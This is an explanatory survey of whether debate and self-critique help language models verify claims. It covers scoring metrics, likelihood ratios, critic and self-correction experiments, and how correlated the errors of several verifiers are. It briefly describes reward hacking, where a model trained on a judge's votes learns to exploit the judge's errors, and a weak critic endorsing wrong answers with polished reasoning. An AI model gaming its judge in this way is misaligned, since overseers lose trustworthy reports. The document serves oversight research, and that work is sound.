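# Whether multi-round debate and self-critique improve verification of claims by language models

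## What are debate and self-critique, and what would count as verifying a claim?

Debate and self-critique use language models to check what language models have written. In self-critique, a model reviews its own answer and may revise it. In debate, two or more models exchange arguments about an answer, and then they vote or a separate judge decides. Most work on self-critique and on debate with a vote aims to make answers more accurate. Debate before a judge comes from AI safety research, where researchers worry that people will have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

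A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and computing again. Most systems pick partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable option, but at higher temperatures it can give different answers each time it is asked the same question.

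A prompt, the text a user supplies, can give a model a role. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model play both a solver and a critic of the solver's work. They prompted the critic either to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, or to present the strongest evidence against the solution. A critic prompted to argue against a solution will object even to a perfect one, so its objecting is weak evidence of a flaw until someone checks whether the objection holds up.

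A claim is a statement or answer that can be right or wrong, such as a solution, a proof step or a reported bug. The model that makes the claim is the proposer, a critic looks for faults in it, and a judge (a model or a person) gives the final verdict. Verifying a claim means deciding whether it is right using a check that would have given a different result if the claim were wrong. Running a program on inputs with known outputs is such a check, at least for the errors those inputs can expose. A model's favourable report, however detailed, is not one if the model would have written a favourable report even if the claim were wrong.

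### Better answers and correct labels

Research in this area has two aims, producing a better answer and labeling a given claim as right or wrong, and papers often mix them.

A puzzle shows the difference. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) prints a transcript in which one model at one point answered 560, because it had also subtracted 35 from the emeralds and counted 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 of them.

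A procedure for improving answers succeeds here if it ends with 595, while a procedure for labelling answers succeeds if it marks 560 as wrong. A model could reach 595 by ignoring 560 and solving the puzzle afresh. It could also reject 560 without ever reaching 595, by noticing that twice 140 is not 245. So a high score for final answers doesn't show whether the procedure's approval of someone else's answer is evidence that the answer is correct.

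Some experiments are designed to separate verifying an answer from producing one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) score only whether a judge labels the proposer's answer correctly, and their critic evaluates that answer without offering a rival one. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), four models each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions and reviewed the other three models' answers, producing 8,000 answers and 24,000 reviews that could be scored as separate skills. However, the answer the system could release after a review was the reviewer's own, so some of the apparent reviewing skill may be solving skill.

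### Four arrangements, and one wrong claim

**Self-critique** runs as a loop. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave it its standard form, as three kinds of call to one model M, with a different prompt p for each job:

y₀ = M(p_gen, x)

fbₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

Here x is the question, y₀ the first answer, fbₜ the feedback on version t, and yₜ₊₁ the revision, which the model writes using all earlier versions and feedback. The loop ends after a fixed number of passes (at most four in their experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that the pattern builds on Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model evaluated outputs against written principles.

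Suppose y₀ is 560. Useful feedback would identify that the total for the emeralds is 35 too low, and y₁ would be 595. But the feedback may be that everything looks good, as it mostly was when Madaan and colleagues tested ChatGPT on maths problems. The loop then stops, and 560 becomes the final answer after the model has wrongly judged it correct.

**A separate critic** runs in a different session from the proposer, and sometimes on a different model. The proposer writes a claim, the critic receives the question and the claim and returns a verdict or a list of faults, and someone decides what to do with that response. Designs differ in what the critic sees and how much power it has. In the research system of *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent running gpt-6.1-sol sends its five best candidate questions to a critic running gpt-6-astra, without its own scores and ranking,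 so the critic cannot simply echo them. The critic returns one critique, and the agent decides which points to adopt. In the chest example, a critic in this position could spot the wrong count of emeralds and the proposer could still keep 560.

In **peer debate**, introduced by Du and colleagues, several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and is asked to update its own, for one or more rounds. If the copies still disagree, a majority vote picks the answer. The debate produces an answer to the question, so it labels a given claim only indirectly, by whether the claim matches that answer.

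The claim of 560 comes from such an exchange. In the first round, one copy guessed 225 gems and the other calculated 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560 while the other stayed at 595. In the last round both gave 595, which is correct, but the message in which the first copy gave up 560 contains no calculation. The copy says it agrees with the other solution and repeats that solution's numbers. It could have written the same kind of message if the other solution had been wrong.

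Researchers do not agree on what counts as peer debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. Their own definition excludes self-reflection by a single model and one-way feedback, so neither self-critique nor feedback from a separate critic counts as debate. Most of the designs they catalogue let every model read every other model's full text and end with a vote. They think the field adopted this pattern by convention, without comparing alternatives.

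**Judged debate** is older than either Self-Refine or peer debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, defined it as a game:

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one agent's gain is the other's loss.

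The proposal depends on a conjecture that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

In the chest example, one debater defends 560 and the other 595. The one defending 595 can quote the line 2 × 140 − 35 and ask where the puzzle takes 35 from the emeralds. The judge then has to compare that line with one sentence of the puzzle, rather than follow the whole solution. The other debater may reply with a plausible reading of the puzzle that would justify the subtraction, and a weak judge may accept it.

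Debate is attractive because it might let a judge settle questions far too large to check directly. Suppose a debater states how many primes lie below an enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but the opponent can demand a separate count for each half of the range, say which one is false, and repeat this within that half until a single number is left. The judge then tests whether that number is prime to decide who wins. This works in theory because every step is exact and both players play perfectly, but arguments in ordinary language don't guarantee either condition.

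Later experiments changed the rules in ways that affect the results. Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, whereas many later experiments assign each debater a side. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer if it finds nothing wrong, which makes judged debate similar to having a separate critic report to a judge.

### Scoring the verdicts

A verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Take an invented judge who reads 100 claims, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

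| | Claim is right (80) | Claim is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves (69) | 64 correct approvals | 5 false endorsements |
| Judge rejects (31) | 16 false rejections | 15 correct rejections |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here (64 + 15) / 100, or 79%. A judge that approves every claim would be correct on all 80 right claims and incorrect on all 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 80%. It would therefore score higher than the first judge, even though its verdict doesn't depend on the claim.

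Other measures reveal it. Recall is the share of a class of claims that the judge labels correctly, here 64/80 for right claims and 15/20 for wrong ones. Precision is the share of the judge's approvals or rejections that are correct, here 64/69 for approvals and 15/31 for rejections. The F1 score combines precision and recall for one class, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for right and wrong claims, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one.

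| | Accuracy | F1, right claims | F1, wrong claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the table above | 79% | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Judge that approves everything | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 |

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 for this reason, and because some arrangements make a judge favour one verdict whether claims are right or wrong, which can raise or lower accuracy depending only on the mix of claims. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is also calculated from all four cells. It is about 0.48 for the judge in the table and, by convention, 0 for any judge that always gives the same verdict. The table also gives the likelihood ratio, which is the share of right claims approved divided by the share of wrong claims approved (80% / 25%, or 3.2, here).

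The problem is not hypothetical. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, compared the verdicts of an automated paper reviewer with real conference decisions. On papers from 2017 to 2024 its accuracy was 0.65, and a rule that rejects every paper also scored 0.65. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for accepted and for rejected papers, separates them: 0.69 for the reviewer and 0.50 for the rule. (The ground truth in this comparison is what a conference decided, and a conference can accept a paper whose claims are false.)

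### What a fair comparison needs

An arrangement adds something only relative to what would have happened without it, and three comparisons matter.

The simplest baseline is no review, where the judge answers the question alone or sees the proposer's answer with no argument for or against it. If the judge's verdicts are as good that way, the debate has not improved them. When the debaters can read a document that the judge cannot, a gain over this baseline may come from the quotations they pass on rather than from the argument exposing an error.

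Peer debate needs to beat independent voting, or self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. The method samples several answers independently and takes the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can select the right answer even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its errors are scattered over many different answers. If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select that wrong answer.

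A debate should be compared with a majority vote over the same number of answers. Three models that answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, so the vote should also use nine. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers. A vote over three separate samples is right 65% of the time, and a vote over nine 73%. A debate that reached 70% would be more accurate than the vote over three but less accurate than the vote over nine. Even with nine answers each, the comparison slightly favours the debate, because the debaters also read each other's text, which takes more computation.

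Judged debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, nobody opposes it, and the judge decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the idea to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and notes that it has the same structure as the everyday case of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran consultancy twice on each question, assigning the consultant the right answer once and the wrong answer once. They concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate, because half of the advocacy is for a falsehood. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use these systems and harder for debate to beat.

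### Where the verdicts count

Automated research systems use model reviewers to decide which outputs to accept. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes systems whose built-in reviewer decides whether a generated paper is worth keeping. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, a critic accepts or rejects each draft proof. On one problem, it accepted a proof that human referees later rejected. On another, it rejected a solution at every stage, though the referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. Some reviewers can give more than two verdicts. The brain-imaging platform in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) marks each claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.

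Code review is the largest use by volume. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model reviews every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. The claim is usually "there is a bug in this line", so precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports. OpenAI gave up some recall for precision because it believed engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. As a result, the absence of a comment is weaker evidence about the code than a comment is, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. In the system that Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes, several agents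 search for bugs in parallel and a further step tries to filter out false alarms, but a person still has to approve the change.

Verdicts also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model's outputs are scored and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. In the debate training of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a judge model votes eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward is the share of favourable votes. A false rejection withholds reward from a good answer, as Elasky and colleagues observe, while a false endorsement reinforces flawed reasoning. Over many rounds of training, the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

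## How much should a critic's verdict change confidence in a claim?

A critic's approval is evidence for a claim only if the critic approves right claims more often than wrong ones. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Write R for "the claim is right", W for "the claim is wrong" and A for "the critic approves". Then

P(R | A) = P(A | R) × P(R) / P(A)

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

Here P(R) is the probability that the claim is right before anyone reviews it, and P(R | A) is that probability once the critic has approved. Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(A):

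P(R | A) / P(W | A) = [P(R) / P(W)] × [P(A | R) / P(A | W)]

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4. The last line means that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For the invented judge who read 80 right and 20 wrong claims, the prior odds are 4 and the likelihood ratio of an approval is 3.2. The posterior odds are therefore 12.8, which is a probability of 12.8 / 13.8, or 93%. Counting approvals directly gives the same figure, since 64 of the judge's 69 approvals were correct.

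A rejection multiplies the odds that a claim is wrong by a likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the critic rejects wrong claims divided by the rate at which it rejects right ones. Acceptance has a separate ratio, and a critic can have a high ratio for one verdict and a low ratio for the other.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the rule for approvals and points out that one approval can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most the critic's ratio, however the proposer arrived at the claim. If the ratio is 1, the approval leaves the odds unchanged.

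The probability that a claim is correct after a critic's verdict depends as much on the prior probability as on the verdict's likelihood ratio. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in 72% of men with the disease and 7% of men without it, a likelihood ratio of about 10. For an 80-year-old with an assumed prior of 80%, a positive result raises the probability of cancer to about 98%. For a 25-year-old with a prior of 0.5%, the same result leaves it below 5%. Likewise, if a proposer almost never solves a certain kind of problem, its latest solution is probably still wrong even after a fairly good critic approves it.

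The ratio also depends on whose claims the critic reads. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check each other's solutions. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its approval ratio could therefore be at most 3.1 (1 / 0.32) for Llama's solutions and 1.2 (1 / 0.83) for Qwen3's, even if it approved every right solution. Zhou and colleagues think this is because strong models make mistakes early and then reason consistently from them, while weak models contradict themselves. These are old models, but a ratio measured on one proposer's claims may still be badly wrong for another's.

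### Three critics, one set of answers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gives enough detail to work out both ratios for three critics. The proposer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad problems once each and got 52 right. All the answers were numbers, so a program could grade them exactly. Tanveer then gave the same 100 solutions to three critics:

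- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself (self-review)
- gpt-oss-20b, a mid-tier model from another family
- Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model that can solve almost none of these problems

Each critic saw the problem and the solution, but not the ground truth, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. All the critics read the same solutions, so differences between their verdicts can't come from variation in the proposer's output.

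| Critic | Right, approved | Wrong, approved | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 34 | 7 | 18 | 41 |
| Other family | 51 | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Weak | 52 | 46 | 0 | 2 |

Self-review approved 34 of the 52 right answers (65%) and 7 of the 48 wrong ones (15%), so its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. The prior odds that an answer is right are 52 / 48, or 1.08. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4.86, or an 83% probability that an approved answer is right. The next table shows the same calculation for every verdict. Tanveer does not report these ratios, which are calculated from the counts in the paper's tables.

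| Critic | Ratio of an approval, favouring "right" | Chance the answer is right after approval | Ratio of a rejection, favouring "wrong" | Chance the answer is right after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 4.5 | 83% | 2.5 | 31% |
| Other family | 2.2 | 71% | 29 | 4% |
| Weak | 1.04 | 53% | not defined (2 rejections) | 0 of 2 |

Self-review's approvals were more informative than the other-family critic's, but its rejections were less informative. It rejected 59 answers, which left few wrong ones to approve, but 18 of those it rejected were right. The other-family critic rejected only 28, and one of those was right. A single score such as balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference, since it is 0.75 for self-review and 0.77 for the other-family critic.

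The better critic depends on how its verdicts are used. Someone who publishes approved answers and discards the rest would get 41 answers from self-review, 83% of them right, or 72 from the other-family critic, 71% of them right. Someone who sends rejected answers back for repair has more reason to choose the other-family critic, because nearly everything it rejects needs repair.

The weak critic's approval raises confidence only from 52% to 53%, even though its reviews could look sound. Tanveer describes it restating the proposer's reasoning in polished language and declaring it correct. In one case, it explained why a solution had the right region, boundary and area, and endorsed the final answer of 6 when the reference answer was 133.

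Some of these ratios are uncertain. The figure of 29 is based on a single false rejection, and with three it would be about 10. That would still be well above self-review's 2.5, and the difference in false rejections is much too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.000015).

The experiment doesn't settle which critic's approval was stronger evidence. Sixteen of the other-family critic's reviews were unreadable because they hit its provider's rate limit, and Tanveer counted them as approvals, so only 56 of its 72 approvals were actual verdicts. If all 16 unreadable reviews concerned wrong answers, the critic approved 51 right and 5 wrong answers, and its approval should raise confidence to 91%. If all 16 concerned right answers, the figure is 63%. The figure for self-review, 83%, lies between the two.

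Because of the same rate limit, Tanveer showed every critic only the last 2,000 characters of a solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing. A critic's approval of a longer solution therefore doesn't cover its opening steps, and a critic may have rejected some right answers because it couldn't see the justification. The shortening also changed the behaviour of the weak critic, which had mostly returned empty text when given the longer input.

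The experiment covers only one proposer, one critic prompt and one band of difficulty. The critics also differ in family, capability and whether they wrote the solution, so any of these differences could explain why the other-family critic's rejections were so reliable. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that checking across families is often more useful than self-checking.

### What the rejections led to

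After a rejection, the proposer received its own solution and the critique and wrote one revision. Tanveer sorted the rejections by what happened to the answer:

| Outcome | Self-review | Other family | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair (wrong to right) | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage (right to wrong) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A new wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| No change, answer wrong | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| No change, answer right | 15 | 1 | 0 |
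| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Final accuracy is the original 52 plus repairs minus damage. The 12-point gain with the other-family critic is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005), but the 6-point gain with self-review could be (p = 0.146). The difference between the two final accuracies could also be chance (p = 0.238), and Tanveer doesn't claim that one critic beat the other on that measure. The weak critic changed no answers but doubled the tokens (word fragments that models read and write) used per problem.

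Tanveer concludes that catching errors and improving answers are "inversely ordered" across the critics, but this holds only for the first two. The third caught the fewest errors and also improved answers the least. A safer reading is that the share of errors a critic catches is a poor guide to its value unless we also know how many right answers it rejects.

Self-review rejected 18 correct answers but damaged only three, because the proposer returned the same answer in the other 15 cases. Had the proposer changed all 18, final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% with no review. The number of damaged answers can therefore understate how often a critic is wrong. The same critic would do more damage in a pipeline whose proposer changed its answer more often after a rejection.

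In one of the three damaged answers, the proposer first gave the correct answer, 17. The self-review said the solution had wrongly assumed 17 distinct circles, and cited a theorem about nine points on a circle to argue for a smaller count. The proposer complied and changed its answer to 7.

Each problem has a single correct number, so the three right answers that the proposer changed had to become wrong, though Tanveer stresses this result. It is more informative that the proposer kept its answer after 15 of 18 rejections of right answers (83%) but after only 9 of 41 rejections of wrong ones (22%). Tanveer calls this resistance revision inertia, but inertia alone would not produce such a difference. The proposer may have reworked the problem and reached the same number again, which is more likely when the number is right. Of the 24 answers that it kept after self-review had rejected them,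 15 (63%) were right, a higher share than before any review.

In *Who Should Verify?*, the reviewer's answer replaces the original, so nothing protects a right answer from a bad review. Two reviewers, each right on 803 of 1,000 questions when working alone, reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were right. One reviewer corrected 98 wrong answers but overturned 122 right ones, which left 762 right. The other corrected 93 and overturned 66, which left 813 right. The difference came almost entirely from how many right answers they overturned, since they corrected nearly the same number of wrong ones.

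Proposers also ignore good critiques. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements on 4,181 olympiad-level problems. In the first, a planner, a solver and a reviewer worked in sequence. In the second, three peers discussed an answer and all had to approve it before submission. 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, against 64% in the discussion. But the reviewer's useful critiques changed the next answer only 34% of the time, against 94% in the discussion, and the sequential arrangement solved 85% of the problems while the discussion solved 89%.

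Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap by requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique, but this lowered accuracy. Putting the reviewer's guidance directly into the text the solver was working from narrowed the gap without closing it. Ignored critiques may not fully explain the gap, because the discussion also used about 50% more tokens and let every model see the current answer.

When a proposer changes its answer, confidence in the new answer should be estimated separately. Of the 35 answers that changed after self-review's critiques, 9 were right (26%). Of the 24 that changed after critiques from the other-family critic, 12 were right (50%). *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports a similar result across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, with between 53% and 94% of changed answers wrong. New wrong answers made up 66% of the answers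 that changed after self-review and 50% of those that changed after the other-family critic. Tanveer calls the two critics' rates of new wrong answers almost identical, at 39% and 43%, but calculates them as shares of all rejections.

In the self-review arrangement, approved answers were right 83% of the time and revised answers were right 26% of the time, and no critic checked the revisions. Reporting "reviewed and revised" as though it meant "approved" is therefore a serious mistake in a pipeline.

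### When a second approval adds something

It is tempting to send a claim to several critics and multiply their ratios. For two approvals, A₁ and A₂, the exact rule is

P(A₁, A₂ | R) / P(A₁, A₂ | W) = [P(A₁ | R) / P(A₁ | W)] × [P(A₂ | R, A₁) / P(A₂ | W, A₁)]

The last factor compares how often the second critic approves right claims with how often it approves wrong ones, counting only claims that the first critic approved. It equals the second critic's ordinary ratio if the two critics err independently given the truth, meaning that the first verdict doesn't help predict the second among right claims or among wrong ones. Aksu needs this condition to prove that several ratios multiply. Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients take two tests, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the condition a "strong assumption".

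An exact copy of the first critic adds no independent evidence, because it approves everything the first critic approved, right or wrong. The last factor is therefore 1 / 1, and confidence is still 83% after self-review and its copy have both approved an answer.

Combining Tanveer's self-review with the other-family critic could do better. The other-family critic rejected only one right answer, which self-review had also rejected, so all 34 right answers that self-review approved received both approvals. The gain depends on how many of self-review's 7 wrong approvals the other-family critic would repeat. If its errors were independent of self-review's, it would approve about 3 of the 7 (it approved 21 of 48 wrong answers overall), and an answer with two approvals would be right 92% of the time. If it approved all 7, confidence would stay at 83%, even though the second critic is a different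 model with a respectable ratio.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model check a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and accept the proof only if no check found an error. On 1,000 human-graded proofs, a single check by GPT-5-mini approved 92% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7. With up to seven checks, the figures were 85% and 18%, a ratio of 4.6. Just two independent approvals, each with a ratio of 2.7, would have given a combined ratio of 7.3.

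Still, the extra checks made approval better evidence. They made rejection somewhat weaker evidence, lowering its ratio from about 8 to 5.4, because every additional check is another chance to reject a correct proof. The true drop is probably smaller. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and the human graders had passed, and found critical errors in 10. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks hardly helped, since a majority vote misses an error that only one check in five detects.

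Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains why each further approval is weaker evidence than the one before. Suppose critics always approve right claims, and approve a wrong claim with a probability α that varies from claim to claim, because some mistakes are easy to spot and others are nearly invisible. The likelihood ratio of k approvals is then 1 divided by the average of αᵏ over wrong claims. The first critic rejects most of the easy mistakes, so the wrong claims that reach the second critic are mainly those that this kind of critic tends to miss.

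Han calculates the effect for claims that start at 50%, with critics that approve 30% of wrong claims on average and whose verdicts on the same wrong claim have a correlation of 0.3:

| Approvals | Confidence if errors were independent | Confidence with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

These numbers come from a model with assumed values, not from records of real critics. After five approvals, the formula that assumes independent critics puts the chance of error at about 0.2%, when it is nearly 5%. If critics of one kind all miss the same tenth of wrong claims, no number of their approvals can raise the likelihood ratio above 10, so a claim that started at 50% can't get above 91%. Measured correlations between critics can also be severe. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel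 of nine model judges was worth about two independent votes.

More approvals can even lower confidence in a claim. In another of Han's calculations, critics also reject some right claims, approving 67% of them on average. Hardly any right claim is certain to pass every time, but some wrong claims almost always pass. Confidence peaks at 79% after five approvals and falls to 62% after twenty, because by then critics have rejected most right claims at least once, and wrong claims they can't detect make up a growing share of those that have passed every time.

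## Can a model find and fix errors in its own answers?

A model can often fix its own answer when the answer is easy to check, as in a puzzle with rules it can test one by one. On most other questions, reviewing and revising its work usually changes its accuracy by only a few percentage points, up or down.

In each pass of the self-critique loop, a model has to detect an error, locate it and repair it. These are different abilities, and a model that lacks any of them can end with a wrong answer. In the chest example, a model might not detect that 560 is wrong. It might detect the error but wrongly trace it to the number of rubies. Or it might correctly trace the error to the emeralds and then miscount them again. Most prompts combine all three steps, so a poor final score doesn't show which one failed.

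Suppose a model gets a share a of questions right. In one pass it changes a share d of its wrong answers, and a share r of those changes are right. It also changes a share f of its right answers, which makes them wrong if each question has only one correct answer. Its accuracy after the pass is

a + (1 − a) × d × r − a × f

If d = 60% and r = 40%, a model that starts at 80% accuracy gains 4.8 points from repairs, but loses that gain if it changes 6% of its right answers. For a model that starts at 95%, the gain is 1.2 points, and changing 1.3% of its right answers cancels it. Fewer false alarms are enough to cancel the gain in more accurate models, which is one reason self-critique tends to help them less.

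### Early gains and the stopping rule

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) credits two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, with establishing this loop. Self-Refine improved many kinds of output, but better output isn't always more accurate. The paper also describes a later study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent.

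In Reflexion, after attempting a task, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the system shows it that reflection on later attempts. Reflexion solved 91% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and Tayal and colleagues attribute this to verbal self-reflection alone. However, *Viva La Vida* (2026) points out that the reflections depended on an observable sign of success or failure. A model can learn something from a failed test that it may not learn by rereading its program.

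Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied what happens without such a signal, which they call intrinsic self-correction. They found that models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes got worse. Some earlier gains had depended on the ground truth, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

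If a loop stops as soon as the answer matches the ground truth, it can never change a right answer to a wrong one, so f is zero and even random guessing raises accuracy. For example, if a model gets 80% of four-option questions right, then guesses once at random among the other three options on each question it got wrong, its accuracy will rise to 86.7%.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested models on 709 items in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* Each item gave a maths question, an answer to it and four rationales, and the model had to choose the rationale that best fit the answer. They then told each model whether its choice was right and let it revise. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rose from 80.1% to 86.5%. But it corrected only 33.4% of its wrong choices, compared with the 33.3% expected from picking at random among the other three options. Its new choices were no better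 than guesses, so the gain came from being told which choices to change.

### Which step fails?

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately on the models of the time. The models struggled to find even objective, unambiguous mistakes. When the researchers told a model where its mistake was and had it continue from there, results improved on all five reasoning tasks. They concluded that the main obstacle is finding errors. A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, also identified feedback as the main obstacle, and found that self-correction works with reliable external feedback or large-scale training in self-correction.

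*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have trouble identifying the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they are given a reference solution.

But finding errors isn't always the bottleneck. The five models in the main experiment by Tao and colleagues changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Repair was the weaker step for several of them:

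| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired after being told they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 41.3% |
| Random choice among the other options | – | 33.3% |

Mistral and Llama did much worse than chance, presumably because they repeated the rejected answer or moved to another tempting wrong one.

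Knowing where an error is may not be enough either. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a small classifier read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and flagged 200 arithmetic steps, 178 of which were wrong. When asked to recompute the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 21 of the wrong ones (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. This seems to conflict with the result of Tyen and colleagues, but knowing the location helps only if the model can do the step correctly on a second try. If it can't multiply two large numbers, for example, learning that its product is wrong won't help much.

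*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives another reason not to judge a model by how many errors it detects. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model detected only 10%, but both corrected their errors about 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Some experiments plant errors in a model's output, because natural errors are expensive to label. In 2025, *Self-Correction Bench* tested 14 open models on the same errors placed in a user's message and in their own output. None were reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output, though they could identify such errors in the user's text. Appending the word "Wait" cut this failure rate by 89.3%, which suggests that the models already had much of the necessary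 ability but weren't using it.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open reasoning models. On grade-school maths problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Phan and colleagues call the first behaviour hidden self-correction. It persisted when they hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning, so the models weren't simply solving the problem again. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected itself more often, in 43% of the grade-school problems and 82% of harder ones.

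The models rarely recovered when the errors were their own. On the grade-school problems, the smallest DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning 17.5% of the time. It still gave the right final answer in about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9% of all cases. In the other combinations of model and dataset, between zero and 9% of wrong conclusions were followed by a right final answer.

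Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how well models catch their own mistakes. A model can easily spot an error it would almost never make, such as 3 + 4 = 6. But when its own reasoning ends in a wrong conclusion, the model has already failed to catch the error once.

### Revising or just answering again

A second pass gives a model another chance at the question, so its accuracy could improve even if it finds no errors. Tao and colleagues tested this by having each model revise its earlier answer ten times and answer the question again ten times without seeing that answer.

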